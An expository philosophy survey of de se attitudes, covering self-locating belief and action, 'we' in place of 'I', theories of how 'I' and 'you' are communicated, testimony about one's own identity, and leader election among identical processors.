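Ninan, in *What is the Problem of De Se Attitudes?* (2016), and Torre have challenged the sceptics with pairs like John and David. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, from its *Supplement to Self-Consciousness*, François ducks, while Anais, who shares all the relevant third-person beliefs and desires, runs for help. The Action Inventory Model can explain this difference by their abilities, since François can make François duck and Anais can't.

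This explanation works less well for Perry's supermarket case. Perry could have straightened the torn sack at any time, so his abilities didn't change when he realised it was his. Cappelen and Dever might say this is the Superman puzzle again, because he wanted the messy shopper to fix the sack but hadn't matched "the messy shopper" with anything in his inventory. But the inventory then has to list his actions under some name or description of him, and he will stop pushing the cart only if he connects "the messy shopper" with that one, rather than with any other name for him. It is hard to see how such a name differs from Millikan's "@RM".

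The same problem comes up with Cappelen and Dever's robot, Robbie. His map of the world shows him as one object among many, labelled "R". To put a book on a table, his program finds the book closest to R, closes the gap between R and the book, and then moves the book. Cappelen and Dever say that Robbie has no de se states, because the map doesn't represent him any differently from other things. That is true of the map, but the program treats R differently from every other label, and this seems to be what makes "R" a self-name. If we moved the label to another robot's position on the map, Robbie would set off in the wrong direction.

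Cappelen and Dever expect a reply like this, and warn that if "first-personal belief" just means whatever belief is enough to produce action, then it is trivial that action requires one. The warning is fair, but we don't have to define the term so broadly. The particular function of a self-name is to connect information about one object on the map with the movements the robot can make.

Cappelen and Dever also describe a version of Robbie without the label. If his arms are fixed in place, he can get by tracking only the objects around him and moving when one reaches a certain spot. His programmers know that his arms are there, but nothing in Robbie represents it. Cappelen and Dever call it the overrepresentation fallacy to insist that something must. A baseball player catching a fly ball has to run so that the tangent of the ball's apparent angle of elevation changes at a constant rate, but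 he doesn't need beliefs about tangents. I think they are right about this Robbie, who is in much the same position as Millikan's bees.

### Could "we" replace "I"?

Roelofs (2017), in *Rational Agency without Self-Knowledge*, asks whether agents could think only in terms of "we" and never know which member of the group they were. The question is about agents who reason as adult humans do, since a dog presumably acts without a concept of "I". In Roelofs's main example, two people a century from now, Alfie and Bettie, decide to become "hyper-married". Implants connect their brains, and the couple learn to treat their two bodies roughly as you treat your two hands. Roelofs examines four things a rational agent might seem to need "I" for.

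If someone asks why you are doing something and you say "I didn't know I was doing that", you probably weren't doing it intentionally. But suppose Alfie says, "I didn't know whether it was me or Bettie, but whichever of us is doing it, we're doing it to save money." He has given a reason for the action, so it seems he can act intentionally while knowing only what "we" are doing.

Suppose Bettie decides, "Let's take off these burning pants", and Alfie is the one wearing them. She can't ask Alfie to do it, because she doesn't know that she isn't Alfie. So for her knowledge to lead to action, her decision has to move his body as directly as your decisions move your own arm, without her working out how. Roelofs calls this "motor vulnerability". An implant could provide it by detecting a state in Bettie's brain and producing a state in the motor areas of Alfie's.

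*Understanding one's own reasoning.* The philosopher Tyler Burge argued that reflective reasoners need "I" to mark the beliefs that they can correct directly. I can change my own belief when I find a mistake in it, but I have to persuade you to change yours. For "we" to mark these beliefs instead, Alfie and Bettie must each be able to correct the other's beliefs directly, by appealing to reasons and not by force. They must also automatically have the gist of each other's evidence, because otherwise a correction that is reasonable for one might not be reasonable for the other.

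*Knowing one's reasons.* If I have special reasons to look after my own welfare and keep my own promises, I need to know who I am to know what my reasons are. A utilitarian doesn't have this problem, because she thinks everyone ultimately has the same reasons. If Alfie and Bettie aren't utilitarians, they could do without this knowledge only if they cared about each other's welfare as much as their own and agreed that each may make promises and sacrifices on behalf of both.

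This last requirement is awkward for agents who have never known who they were. Roelofs imagines two artificial intelligences, Alphex and Betex, neither of which knows which one it is. Each promises that *if it is Betex*, it will honor promises that Alphex makes on its behalf. Alphex's promise is empty, but neither can tell whether its own promise is the empty one. Roelofs isn't sure whether Betex's promise is fully valid. But if it is even partly valid, Alphex gains a little authority to speak for Betex, which the two could increase by repeating the promises.

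An obvious objection is that Alfie and Bettie would have become one agent with two bodies, whose "we" is really an "I". The philosopher Carol Rovane, for example, counts agents by their rational points of view, and these two would share nearly everything that makes one up. Roelofs agrees that the couple would be an agent, but argues that its members would be agents too. When Bettie thinks "we need bread", her "we" refers to the couple, which isn't identical with her. The couple has the same thought, and for the couple the thought is about itself.

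However many agents the example involves, it makes it plausible that "I" isn't the only concept that can connect beliefs to action. But "we" is an indexical too, and it has to pick out the right pair. If Alfie and Bettie read that "the hyper-married couple on Elm Street" are on fire, they won't act until they realise, "We are that couple." They can act without settling which of them they are only because the implants carry each decision to the right body.

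### Getting from a description to a movement

If a god could bring about anything just by thinking of it, he wouldn't need to know who or where he was. Most agents can directly move only their own bodies, and have to use them to affect everything else. So something has to connect what they know about the world with the particular limbs they can move.

Sometimes the agent's body or surroundings provide this connection. A dog whose fur is on fire feels the heat where the fire is, and Robbie's programmers put his fixed arms where the objects would be. In these cases the agent gets information that is already relative to itself, so it may not need any belief about who it is.

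The situation is different when the information comes as a description that anyone could use. In one of Millikan's examples, she is a prisoner, and a guard tells her that the trigger for the cell door is directly under her left index finger. She doesn't need to look for it, because she knows how to press that finger. But suppose the guard instead announces to the whole corridor that the trigger is under *Ruth Millikan's* left index finger. Every prisoner now has the same information, and Millikan can use it to get out only if she connects that name with the finger she can press. She might do this with an "I", with "@RM", or, in unusual cases, with a "we". If she has forgotten her name, she could believe everything the guard said and still not press the trigger.

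## What does a listener learn when a speaker says "I"?

A man who thinks "I am wounded" can tell other people, and they can send for help. But they can't come to hold the belief he would express in those words, since they aren't wounded. Frege's *Der Gedanke* ("The Thought", 1918) approaches this problem with a story. Dr. Gustav Lauben says, "I have been wounded." Leo Peter hears him and a few days later tells people, "Dr. Gustav Lauben has been wounded." Rudolf Lingens, whose name Perry later gave to his amnesiac, hears both statements. Frege argues that if they expressed the same thought, Lingens should know at once that they were about the same thing. But Lingens may not know that the first speaker was Dr. Lauben. He could then understand both sentences without realising that they are about one man, so Frege concludes that they express different thoughts.

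Names can also cause this trouble. Suppose Peter knows Lauben only as the doctor who lives in a certain house, and Herbert Garner knows him only as the man born in a certain town on 13 September 1875. Frege thinks that Peter and Garner don't speak the same language as far as Lauben's name is concerned. "I" raises a further difficulty, because Frege thinks that Lauben thinks of himself in a way that nobody else can. Lauben therefore needs a second meaning of "I" for talking to other people.

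Frege was less strict about days. He held that a thought you expressed yesterday using "today" can be expressed now using "yesterday". Skiba, in *Frege's Unthinkable Thoughts*, argues that Frege could have treated "I" and "you" in a similar way, and that the alternative conflicts with his view that every thought can be grasped. On that alternative, "I" has one meaning that only Lauben can give it and another that only Peter can give it. By Frege's rules, these two meanings combine with the meaning of "is taller than" to form a thought. Only someone who was both Lauben and Peter could think it, so nobody can.

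Skiba responds that a thought doesn't have one fixed set of parts. Frege accepted that "A is heavier than B" and "B is lighter than A" express the same thought. Lauben's "I am wounded" and Peter's "You are wounded" could also express one thought, which Lauben grasps in a way that only he can. The two men can then share the thought, and Lauben's private way of grasping it explains why only he shouts for help. However, he can't pass that way of grasping it on to Peter.

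### The package-delivery model

It is natural to think of communication as a kind of delivery. A speaker believes something and puts it into words, and if the hearer understands and trusts her, the hearer comes to believe it too. Philosophers call this the package-delivery model. Weber, in *Centered Communication*, divides it into two principles:

- *Mind to speech*: an utterance has the same content as a belief that the speaker is expressing.
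- *Speech to mind*: the hearer acquires a belief with the same content as the utterance.

This works well for "The glue dissolves in acetone". It doesn't work in an example from Ninan (2009), in *De Se Attitudes*, where John tells Mary, "My pants are on fire." On Lewis's theory, and ignoring times, the content of John's belief is a set of centered worlds:

{(*w*, *x*): *x*'s pants are on fire in *w*}

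If Mary came to believe this, the individual at the center would be Mary. She would falsely think that her own pants were on fire, and she wouldn't bring John a bucket of water. Perry's theory has the same problem, because John's belief state would be the wrong one for Mary. Inventing a better language wouldn't solve it either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that being in the "I am David Hume" state is great for Hume, but not for anyone he talks to.

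Weber points out that the trouble comes from combining three claims. One is that some beliefs have centered contents, another is that we can express these contents in ordinary sentences, and the third is that successful communication works by package delivery. Stalnaker, who first noticed the conflict in 1981, responded by rejecting centered contents. Weber finds this surprising, since belief seems more basic than communication, and it would be more natural to change our theory of communication. The repairs below do this in different ways. (Philosophers have also applied them to memory, treating a person's earlier self as the speaker.)

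### Recentering

Weber's own proposal, the Recentering model, keeps the mind-to-speech principle but gives up the speech-to-mind principle. John expresses exactly what he believes, and Mary uses it to work out something else. In the burning-pants case, this happens in four steps:

1. Mary hears the words "My pants are on fire."
2. She knows that this sentence is true of people whose pants are on fire. She trusts the speaker, so she concludes that he is one of them.
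3. She works out how she is related to the speaker.
4. She concludes that someone with burning pants is talking to her.

Mary's new belief is self-locating, but it differs from John's. She doesn't need to know much about him for step 3. Even in the dark, she can think of him as the person who produced the words she is hearing. If she also sees that he is standing by the door, she learns that the man by the door needs water, and if she recognises him, she learns that John does.

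In another of Weber's examples, two people are walking through a minefield in fog, and one calls out, "There is a mine over here." The other can't see where the voice is coming from, but she can tell that it is close, so she learns that there is a mine near her. Neither needs to know their location on a map. This is an advantage over theories on which the sentence expresses an uncentered proposition about a particular place, because the hearer might not know which place it is.

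Weber argues that a hearer needn't go through all these steps consciously when a friend is on fire, and that there is usually little to work out. Two people in a conversation normally share the time and roughly the place, so a hearer can immediately treat "It is noon" as true of herself.

Weber also considers keeping the other principle instead, so that the content of John's words is what Mary learns, roughly that the person talking to her has burning pants. But John doesn't believe that about himself, so he would not be asserting what he believes. Weber finds this harder to accept than the idea that hearers must work out what they learn from what the speaker says.

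The main drawback of recentering is that we can no longer explain successful communication as two people coming to believe the same thing. Disagreement raises a similar problem. If John says "My pants are on fire" and Mary replies "My pants aren't on fire", they don't disagree, although nobody could have both of the properties they express. If Mary instead replies "*Your* pants aren't on fire", they do disagree, although one person could have both properties, by having burning pants and talking to someone whose pants aren't on fire.

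Weber's solution compares what one person would believe on the strength of each remark. John associates his remark with the belief that his pants are on fire. If he accepted Mary's "Your pants aren't on fire", he would believe that they weren't, which is incompatible with the first belief. If he accepted her "My pants aren't on fire", he would only learn about her pants. So two remarks disagree when a competent person would associate them with incompatible beliefs. This gives the right answers here, but it assumes that the person already knows who is speaking to whom, so it can't explain what it takes for Mary to work that out correctly.

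### One set of possibilities for the whole conversation

Stephan Torre, Ninan, Dirk Kindermann and Stalnaker have developed versions of an approach called *multicentering*, which marks everyone in the conversation instead of just one person. It builds on Stalnaker's earlier account of conversation, in which the participants take certain things for granted, leaving a set of possible worlds open. When someone makes an assertion and the others accept it, they remove the worlds where it is false.

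Multicentering replaces these worlds with triples, each consisting of a world, a time and a list of people. Following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, we can write what John tells Mary as:

{(*w*, *t*, (*x*, *y*)): in *w* at *t*, *x* is addressing *y* and *x*'s pants are on fire}

This isn't enough to solve the problem. As Ninan explains, if the first person on the list always stands for whoever has the belief, then *x* stands for John when John has it and for Mary when Mary has it. So Mary would again conclude that her own pants were on fire.

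Ninan's solution is to fix an order for the whole conversation, such as (John, Mary). The first place then stands for John even when we are describing Mary's beliefs. It doesn't matter which order we choose as long as we keep to it. We can then translate the shared content into an ordinary centered content for each of them. Ignoring times again, they believe:

John: {(*w*, *x*): in *w*, *x* is talking with someone, and *x*'s pants are on fire}

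Mary: {(*w*, *y*): in *w*, *y* is talking with someone whose pants are on fire}

If John had said "*Your* pants are on fire", the shared content would be about *y*'s pants, and Mary would conclude that hers were burning. The content of "I love you" is the set of cases in which *x* loves *y*. Ninan can also distinguish this from the content of "John loves Mary", which could be true even if John and Mary were not *x* and *y*.

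This approach describes a conversation well, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it amounts to a form of recentering for each person's beliefs. John and Mary still end up with different self-locating beliefs. Ninan chose the order (John, Mary), and Mary can use the shared content only if she takes herself to be in the second place, which the set of triples doesn't specify. The approach also needs an addition to cover eavesdroppers. On Ninan's definition, only the people on the list can believe the shared content, but someone listening behind the door could fetch water too.

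### Passing on an uncentered stand-in

Sarah Moss and Stalnaker take a different approach, called decentering. They keep the package-delivery model but deny that speakers ever pass on self-locating beliefs. When John says "My pants are on fire", he might be passing on the uncentered claim that John's pants are on fire, and Mary comes to believe that same claim. John is certain that he is John, so for him the claim is equivalent to "My pants are on fire". Mary is certain that the man talking to her is John, so for her it is equivalent to "The pants of the man talking to me are on fire". In Moss's terms, a self-locating belief is "equivalent given certainties" to some uncentered one.

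The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that everyone already needs to allow that two people can learn the same thing and draw different conclusions from it. For example, if two teachers learn that every student in a class passed, but they know different students in the class, they will draw different conclusions about who passed.

Ninan objects that decentering gives up Lewis's view that uncentered propositions can't capture self-locating information. This objection seems too strong. Decentering limits what people pass on, but Mary still needs a self-locating belief about who is talking to her before she can use what she is told, just as Lewis's Lingens needed one before his reading could help him.

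A more serious problem is that decentering requires a suitable stand-in for every self-locating belief that people can express. Weber, Peter Pagin and Torre all doubt that every such belief has one. If Lingens's pants caught fire in the library, he could shout "My pants are on fire!" without knowing he was Lingens. So the claim that Lingens's pants are on fire can't be the stand-in, because Lingens might not believe it.

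A description might do better than a name, but it won't always be available. Weber imagines a man who thinks the universe is perfectly symmetrical and wonders whether he is Lefty, who lives on the left side, or Righty, who lives on the right. You could help him by saying "You're Lefty", but not by describing Lefty in general terms, because any such description would also fit Righty.

The stand-in could instead be about the words themselves, which Mary can always connect to herself because she is hearing them. Perhaps John tells her that an utterance with a certain sound came from someone whose pants were on fire. But Weber shows that this is too weak. Suppose one person says "It is noon" at eleven, and another says it in exactly the same way at noon. On this view, both say that an utterance with that sound occurs at noon, which is true, yet the person who spoke at eleven was wrong. Similarly,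 a prankster who copied John's shout perfectly would, on this view, be telling the truth as long as John's pants were on fire.

To avoid this, the stand-in has to be about one particular utterance, which Weber names "Hans". John could then pass on the claim that Hans came from someone with burning pants, and Mary could add that Hans is what she is hearing. But it's doubtful that ordinary hearers have beliefs of this kind. Mary might not be able to tell Hans apart from Franz, another utterance that sounds the same. One reply is that her belief is about Hans because Hans caused it, even if she can't tell the two apart. Weber considers this an option, and thinks that keeping the package-delivery model might even be worth the drawbacks.

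Stalnaker can always find an uncentered proposition for the speaker to express, but he concedes that this requires the same haecceitistic differences he used to explain the two gods.

Even when there is a stand-in, it may leave out what the hearer learns. Suppose Mary has never met John, and he tells her, "John's pants are on fire." She might look around for someone called John. If he says "*My* pants are on fire", she knows where to throw the water. If both sentences pass on the claim that John's pants are on fire, it is hard to see why only the second helps her. Mary is like Frege's Lingens, who couldn't tell that the wounded speaker was the man Peter was talking about. A defender of decentering could say that "my" passes on a different stand-in, perhaps the one about Hans, or that Mary learns the rest by noticing who spoke. Weber thinks the difference is too regular to be just a side effect,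 since whoever is speaking, hearers learn something about the speaker from "I" that they may not learn from his name.

### Sharing only what both people can believe

Speakers can safely pass on some self-locating beliefs unchanged. If John and Mary are together and he tells her "We are in Amsterdam", she can ascribe to herself the property of being in Amsterdam with the person she is talking to, which is the same property he ascribes to himself. The same is true of "It's getting hot in here" if they are in the same room. Andy Egan therefore keeps the package-delivery model and excludes only the self-locating beliefs that would cause trouble if passed on unchanged, an approach known as restriction.

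We should then expect languages to have no sentences that are normally used to give hearers beliefs like "I am David Hume" or "I am fifty years old". That seems right, since hearing someone say "I am fifty years old" doesn't normally make hearers think that they are fifty. We should also expect something to go wrong when a speaker tries to share a self-locating belief with someone in a different position.

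This second prediction is less convincing. If John calls Mary from another city and says "It's getting hot in here", she will usually understand him and conclude that it is getting hot where *he* is. Recentering can explain both this call and the conversation in one room. Mary draws a conclusion about her own surroundings only in the room, because there she knows that the speaker is in the same place as her.

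Restriction also leaves most of the burning-pants case unexplained. It correctly rules out John passing on his "My pants are on fire" state, but it doesn't explain what Mary does learn. Egan holds that sentences with "I" pass on something uncentered, so he faces the same questions about stand-ins as Moss.

### Different rules for speakers and hearers

In *Why my I is your you*, Maier (2014) thinks the puzzle comes from looking for one rule that covers both speaking and listening. In his model, people keep what they know about particular things in *mental files*. John, for example, has a file for Mary and a special self-file. When he wants to express a belief involving his self-file, a rule takes him directly to the word "I" or "my", so he doesn't need to know his name or anything else about himself. This is why Lingens can say "I am lost" even though he has forgotten who he is.

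The listener interprets "I" without this rule, much as she interprets "the man" or "she", by looking for someone who fits. Linguists say such words carry a *presupposition*, something the hearer is expected to take for granted, and "I" presupposes that there is one obvious current speaker. When Lingens tells a librarian "I am lost", the librarian looks for a mental file that fits, finds the one for the man standing at his desk, and adds that this man is lost. If John shouts about his pants, Mary does the same with her file for the man who is shouting.

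Hearers can connect "you" directly to their self-files, as speakers do with "I", only when they are the person being addressed. The linguist Hans Kamp proposed a similar rule without this restriction. Maier gives a counterexample in which an NSA agent has hacked Lingens's phone and hears the librarian tell Lingens, "You are in Stanford." By Kamp's rule, the agent would conclude that *she* was in Stanford. Kamp knew about this limitation and accepted that he would need more rules for people who overhear.

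In Maier's model, "you" presupposes that someone is being addressed, and each hearer looks for a file that fits. The agent chooses her file for Lingens. Now suppose the librarian had been giving his girlfriend directions on the phone and never hung up. If she thinks he is still talking to her, she will choose her self-file and wrongly conclude that she is in Stanford. The same rule explains what each hearer comes to believe.

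Maier argues that this is better than recentering because it relies on a mechanism that linguists already need for other words, whereas Weber's model needs a special step. The difference may be smaller than he suggests, because Weber's hearer also has to decide how she is related to the speaker, and the NSA agent wouldn't decide that the speaker was addressing her. Maier gives a more detailed account of how hearers make these decisions. He says much less about how speakers choose their words, which he calls by far the least developed part of research in his framework. For example, a speaker might need to consider which files the hearer has before using a name she may not know.

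### What counts as understanding

If John and Mary don't end up with the same belief, we still need to say what makes their conversation a success. Weber points out that people who accept package delivery face this question too, since different people often associate slightly different contents with the same word and still communicate. Perhaps success only ever requires the two contents to overlap or be similar enough.

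Similarity can't be the whole answer for "I", since Mary would have a belief very similar to John's if she thought that her own pants were on fire. Zhou (2020), in *De Se Communication*, starts from the requirement that both people talk about the same thing. With most words, they can do this by repeating each other. But if John says "I am happy" and Mary replies "I am happy", she has changed the subject. To keep talking about John, she has to translate his "I" as "you".

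Zhou supports this translation by comparing a conversation with one person's reasoning. If you think "I am wet" and "I am cold", you can conclude that you are both wet and cold without checking that you were thinking of the same person each time. Zhou argues that the connection between John's "I" and Mary's "you" is similarly secure, because each of them recognises the other as the person they are talking with. This fits a face-to-face conversation well, but it fits less well when someone reads an unsigned note or listens behind a door, since they may understand the words without being recognised by the writer or speaker.

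A listener can also have a true belief about the right person without understanding the speaker, as Ninan shows with a mirror case. John tells Mary, "Your pants are on fire!" Mary sees herself in a mirror but doesn't recognise herself. She thinks John is talking to the person she sees, and comes to believe that person's pants are on fire. Her belief is true and is about the person John meant, but she hasn't understood him and won't put the fire out. To understand him, she has to realise that she is the one he is talking to. If he had said "*My* pants are on fire", she would have to realise that the person whose pants are on fire is the one speaking.

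So Mary doesn't have to believe what John believes about himself to count as understanding him. All of these accounts agree that when he says "My pants are on fire", she should not adopt the belief he would express in those words. She might form her own self-locating belief, that the man talking to her is on fire, or share with John only the uncentered claim that his pants are burning. In either case, she needs to know her relation to him before she can bring him the water.

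## Can someone else tell you who or where you are?

Suppose Bob works in the Stanford library. He recognises the lost man at his desk from the photograph on a biography and says, "You are Rudolf Lingens." Lingens believes him and now knows who he is, which he hadn't learned from days of reading.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Bob wants Lingens to end up in the state he would express with "I am Rudolf Lingens", but Bob isn't in that state himself, because he doesn't believe that he is Lingens. So Lingens has gained de se knowledge that Bob never had. To explain how, we need to separate what Bob contributed from what Lingens already had.

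### What Bob supplies and what Lingens supplies

Weber works through a similar example, in which a speaker says "You have Groat's disease" and the hearer concludes that she has it. Lingens's reasoning would go like this:

1. Lingens hears "You are Rudolf Lingens."
2. He knows that these words are true if the person the speaker is talking to is Rudolf Lingens.
3. He trusts Bob, so he concludes that the person Bob is talking to is Rudolf Lingens.
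4. He believes, "I am the person Bob is talking to."
5. He concludes, "I am Rudolf Lingens."

Bob's contribution ends at step 3. He knows that the man in front of him is Lingens, and anyone who hears him, such as a student at the next table, can learn that the person he is talking to is Lingens. The student doesn't conclude that she is Lingens, because she knows that Bob isn't talking to her. Step 4 is the only premise that contains an "I", and Lingens had to supply it.

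We can also describe this using centered worlds. Suppose Lingens has narrowed things down to two possibilities. In *w1* the man at Bob's desk is Gustav Lauben, and in *w2* he is Lingens. Before Bob speaks, Lingens's beliefs leave open:

{(*w1*, Lauben), (*w2*, Lingens)}

Bob's message rules out *w1*, leaving only (*w2*, Lingens). The message is uncentered, since it only distinguishes one world from another. Lingens can learn who he is from it because he was already sure that he was the man at the desk, which left only one person he could be in each world.

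By contrast, the beliefs of Anu, the god on the tallest mountain, leave open {(*W*, Anu), (*W*, Bel)}. Both possibilities belong to the same world, so an uncentered message can't rule out just one of them.

Weber argues that we couldn't tell the gods where they are, because a hearer has to perceive the words from somewhere, and neither god perceives the world from any particular place. If we shouted "You are on the tallest mountain" at Anu, both gods would know that someone had shouted this on the tallest mountain, but neither could work out whether the shout was meant for him.

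As a small exception, each god can conclude "I am made of atoms" from the uncentered claim "Everything is made of atoms". But a claim that is true of everyone can't help a god find out which one he is.

### Why a second message doesn't help

Now suppose Lauben is standing next to Lingens at the desk, and Bob spoke without looking up from his screen. Lingens isn't sure which of them Bob meant. Bob could add, "I was talking to you." Lingens learns from this that the person Bob is talking to now is the person Bob was talking to a moment ago. To use this, Lingens has to believe "I am the person Bob is talking to now", and he has no more reason to believe that than he had the first time.

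A third message would have the same problem. If we number the messages, each new one tells Lingens:

the addressee of message *n* is the addressee of message *n* − 1

and he still needs to supply:

"I am the addressee of message *n*"

So however many messages Bob sends, Lingens needs a premise he can't get from any of them. In practice Bob would look up, or tap Lingens on the shoulder. Lingens feels the tap on his own shoulder, much as Elwood Fritchey felt his own hunger, so he doesn't have to work out whose shoulder it is. Bob could say "I mean the man in the plaid shirt", but this would help only if Lingens could see that he himself was wearing one.

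Testimony can therefore add to what people know about their own place in the world, but it can't be the source of all such knowledge. This is a modest conclusion, because anyone who can hear a voice, even Lingens, already has some self-locating information, such as that he is hearing these words now.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a better-known regress, about trust. If you need evidence that people generally tell the truth, you might check what Alice says by asking Bill, and then have to check what Bill says by asking Carly. Some philosophers avoid this by holding that we have a right to believe what people tell us unless we have reason to doubt them. A similar right might make it reasonable for Lingens to assume that Bob is talking to him, but it wouldn't solve his problem, because the assumption would still be his own and contain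 an "I".

### Does understanding "you" take an inference?

*What 'you' and 'I' mean to each other* (Wechsler 2010) gives a theory on which Lingens doesn't need to reason in this way. According to Wechsler, each of us has a "self-notion", much like the self-file in Maier's model. English grammar requires a speaker to use "I" for his self-notion and an addressee to interpret "you" with hers. If Lingens is the addressee, he goes straight from "You are Rudolf Lingens" to "I am Rudolf Lingens".

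When Mary tells Paula "I like you", grammar determines whom "I" refers to for Mary and whom "you" refers to for Paula. Each has to infer whom the other word refers to by working out whom the other person is thinking of.

One of Wechsler's arguments is about a teacher who tells her class, "Write your name at the top of the page." Tommy knows that he should write his own name. If "your" only had to refer to someone the teacher was addressing, Tommy could obey by writing his classmate Mary's name, since the teacher is addressing her too. On Wechsler's theory he can't, because each child has to interpret "your" with his or her own self-notion. Wechsler accepts that a more traditional theory could get the same result, but only by adding an assumption for the purpose.

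Wechsler also relies on surveys of several hundred languages, in which linguists have found no basic plural "you" that covers only the people being addressed. "Y'all", for example, can include your absent friends. Most plurals don't allow this kind of mixed group. "The dogs" can't include a cat. On his theory, each addressee counts herself as part of the group, but "you" doesn't describe its members as addressees, so the group can include other people.

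The third kind of evidence comes from children under about four and children with autism, who often have trouble with these pronouns and sometimes reverse them. Wechsler expects trouble when a child says "you" or hears someone else say "I", because only these uses require thinking about another person's mind.

The linguist Craige Roberts agrees that first- and second-person words are always de se. That view also fits Ninan's observation that "It's raining but you don't believe it's raining" sounds odd, although it could easily be true. Ninan suggests that it sounds odd because the listener couldn't accept it without accepting "It's raining but I don't believe it's raining".

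If Wechsler is right, Lingens's reasoning doesn't include step 4. But we still need that step, or something like it, to explain why he understands. In Ninan's mirror case, Mary knew English but didn't apply "Your pants are on fire!" to herself. In Maier's example, the librarian's girlfriend wrongly applied "You are in Stanford" to herself. So hearers interpret "you" with their self-notions when they *take themselves* to be the addressee, and the word alone can't make them think they are.

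An example from the linguist Philippe Schlenker supports this. Wechsler points out that a speaker who says "You are elected, but you are not" to two people will almost certainly look at one and then at the other. The word is the same both times, so the speaker has to look at each person to show them which "you" is theirs.

However, taking yourself to be the addressee might not require a belief. Perhaps a small child just responds to a face turned towards her. If so, her first de se *belief* could come from being told something, and hearers wouldn't always need earlier ones to build on. She would still have to be sensitive to when people were talking to her, which nobody could have taught her just by telling her. Weber could accept this too, since he says the steps in his model needn't be conscious and may not involve an inference at all.

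### What about "That bird is a kingfisher"?

Another objection to making much of step 4 is that testimony about other things can require a similar step. If a friend says "That bird is a kingfisher", you have to see for yourself which bird she means. We don't usually conclude from this that she can't pass on her knowledge about the bird, so it's unclear why we should treat "You are Rudolf Lingens" differently.

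*The difference between indexicals and demonstratives* (2018) argues that "you" works like "I" and "today" rather than like "she" and "this". The usual view groups it with the latter because the speaker's intentions help to determine whom it refers to. On the paper's account, "you" refers to someone by their role in the utterance. While understanding "that bird" requires finding the bird, understanding "you" requires knowing your own role in the conversation.

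This difference is real, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because the hearer has to add something in both cases. Comparing what the two people believe afterwards is more helpful. Once you have spotted the bird, you and your friend can both be right in thinking "That bird is a kingfisher", whereas Bob and Lingens can't both be right in thinking "I am Rudolf Lingens".

The kingfisher example also depends on self-location more than it first seems to. You see the bird as being in a certain direction from you. If your friend says "It's on the branch to your left", she is relying on your sense of which way left is. You need self-locating information to connect her words to the bird, but that information isn't part of your conclusion about the bird.

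So the objection is correct that hearers often have to connect a speaker's words to something. Lingens's case is unusual because his conclusion is about himself as himself, so Bob can't come to share it by looking more carefully or standing somewhere else.

### Maps, letters and loudspeakers

The biography in the library contains far more information about Lingens than Bob has. Lingens doesn't learn who he is by reading it, because its author wasn't telling any particular reader "This is you".

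Readers can learn where they are from a written message if its position supplies the missing connection. For example, suppose a map on the library wall has an arrow marked "You are here". The person who put it up didn't know who would read it, but she knew readers would be standing in front of it. If Lingens photographs the map and looks at the picture an hour later on another floor, the arrow is no use to him unless he remembers where he took the picture.

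Now suppose he finds a letter that begins, "You left your coat in aisle five." If the letter is for him, he has learned where his coat is. The envelope is addressed to Rudolf Lingens, and almost anyone else could tell from the name whether the letter was theirs.

A speaker can also fail to realize that he is talking to the person he is talking about. In an example from Ninan, John is giving a party and hears that Mary is behaving badly. He runs into Mary, mistakes her for her sister Sue, and says, "Mary has to leave." In a sense, John told Mary that she had to leave, but he didn't tell her *to* leave. Mary will probably still understand that she has to leave, because she knows that she is Mary. If she had amnesia, she might agree with John and go looking for the troublemaker.

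Even when everyone knows who is talking to whom, the speaker may have the wrong person in mind. In an example from *The Self in Question*, a friend tells you she remembers seeing you sell suitcases in a department store. If she later admits she may have seen someone else, you can still sensibly think that *somebody* was selling suitcases. You couldn't do that if you were relying on your own memory of selling them. So a belief about yourself that rests on testimony is not immune to error through misidentification. Bob could be wrong about which man is at his desk, and Lingens about which man Bob is talking to.

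The case is harder when the same message reaches two people who can't tell their situations apart. Suppose Lingens and Lauben both have amnesia and are sitting in identical rooms, and Bob says "You are Rudolf Lingens" over a loudspeaker that serves both rooms. Each man understands the words and concludes that he is Lingens, but only Lingens is right.

It is doubtful whether Lingens now *knows* who he is. If he realises that Bob's message went to both rooms, he shouldn't draw the conclusion. If he doesn't realise this, his belief is true, but he would have formed it in the same way in the other room. Philosophers call a belief "unsafe" if it could easily have been false. Peet (2015) argues in *Testimony, Context, and Miscommunication* that many of the beliefs we form from context-sensitive language are unsafe, although his argument is about ordinary conversations, not loudspeakers.

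Bob could fix the problem by announcing that Lingens is in the room with the red door, as long as only one door is red and each man can see his own. If the rooms match in every way the men can detect, no announcement to both of them will help. (A message can even make someone lose track of who he is. This happens to Dr Evil, a villain in a thought experiment by the philosopher Adam Elga, when he hears that someone has made a perfect duplicate of him.)

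### Identical processors in a ring

So far the messages have come from an outsider who knows the answer. The people in the identical rooms might instead try to work it out by sending messages to each other. Computer scientists have studied a similar problem, called leader election, in which the computers in a network must choose one of themselves to coordinate the rest. In 1980, Dana Angluin proved that identical, deterministic computers connected in a ring can't be sure of doing this by exchanging messages if they have no names or numbers to tell them apart. A computer is deterministic if its state and the messages it receives completely fix what it does next.

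The reasoning is easiest to follow if the processors all work in step:

1. All the processors start in the same state.
2. If they are all in the same state at the start of a round, they all send the same messages to their neighbors, because they are running the same program.
3. So they all receive the same messages, and all move into the same new state.
4. So they are in the same state after every round, and if one of them ever declares itself the leader, they all do.

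It doesn't help if the processors know how many of them there are, or if they send each other everything they have stored, because each would only receive copies of what it already has.

Electing a leader differs from finding out who you are, because there is already a fact about which man is Lingens, whereas no processor is the leader until the others accept it. In a closer example, an engineer has numbered the processors on her diagram and wants each one to compute its own number. By the same reasoning, if one processor outputs "I am number 3", they all will, and all but one will be wrong. This is still only an analogy with self-knowledge, because the theorem is about what the processors do and doesn't assume that they believe anything.

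Randomness can break the tie. Suppose two processors each flip a coin and send the result to the other. If one gets heads and the other gets tails, the one with heads becomes the leader. If not, they flip again. The chance that they are still tied after *k* rounds is (1/2)^*k*, which is less than one in a thousand after ten rounds. A physical difference works too. If each processor has a different serial number, they can pass the numbers around the ring, and the processor with the highest number becomes the leader.

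After the coins have come up differently, the engineer can tell the processors which is which by announcing, "The one that got heads is number 1." But each processor must be able to read its own coin. If it only had a list of the results that didn't show which was its own, it still couldn't tell which processor it was, just as Lingens can't tell from his biography that he is Lingens.

The ring also raises a problem for the man who thinks the universe is perfectly symmetrical and wonders whether he is Lefty or Righty. If a friend tells him "You're Lefty", he can learn who he is from this only if he stops believing that the two sides match perfectly. If they do match, someone on the other side is saying the same words to Righty, and saying something false.

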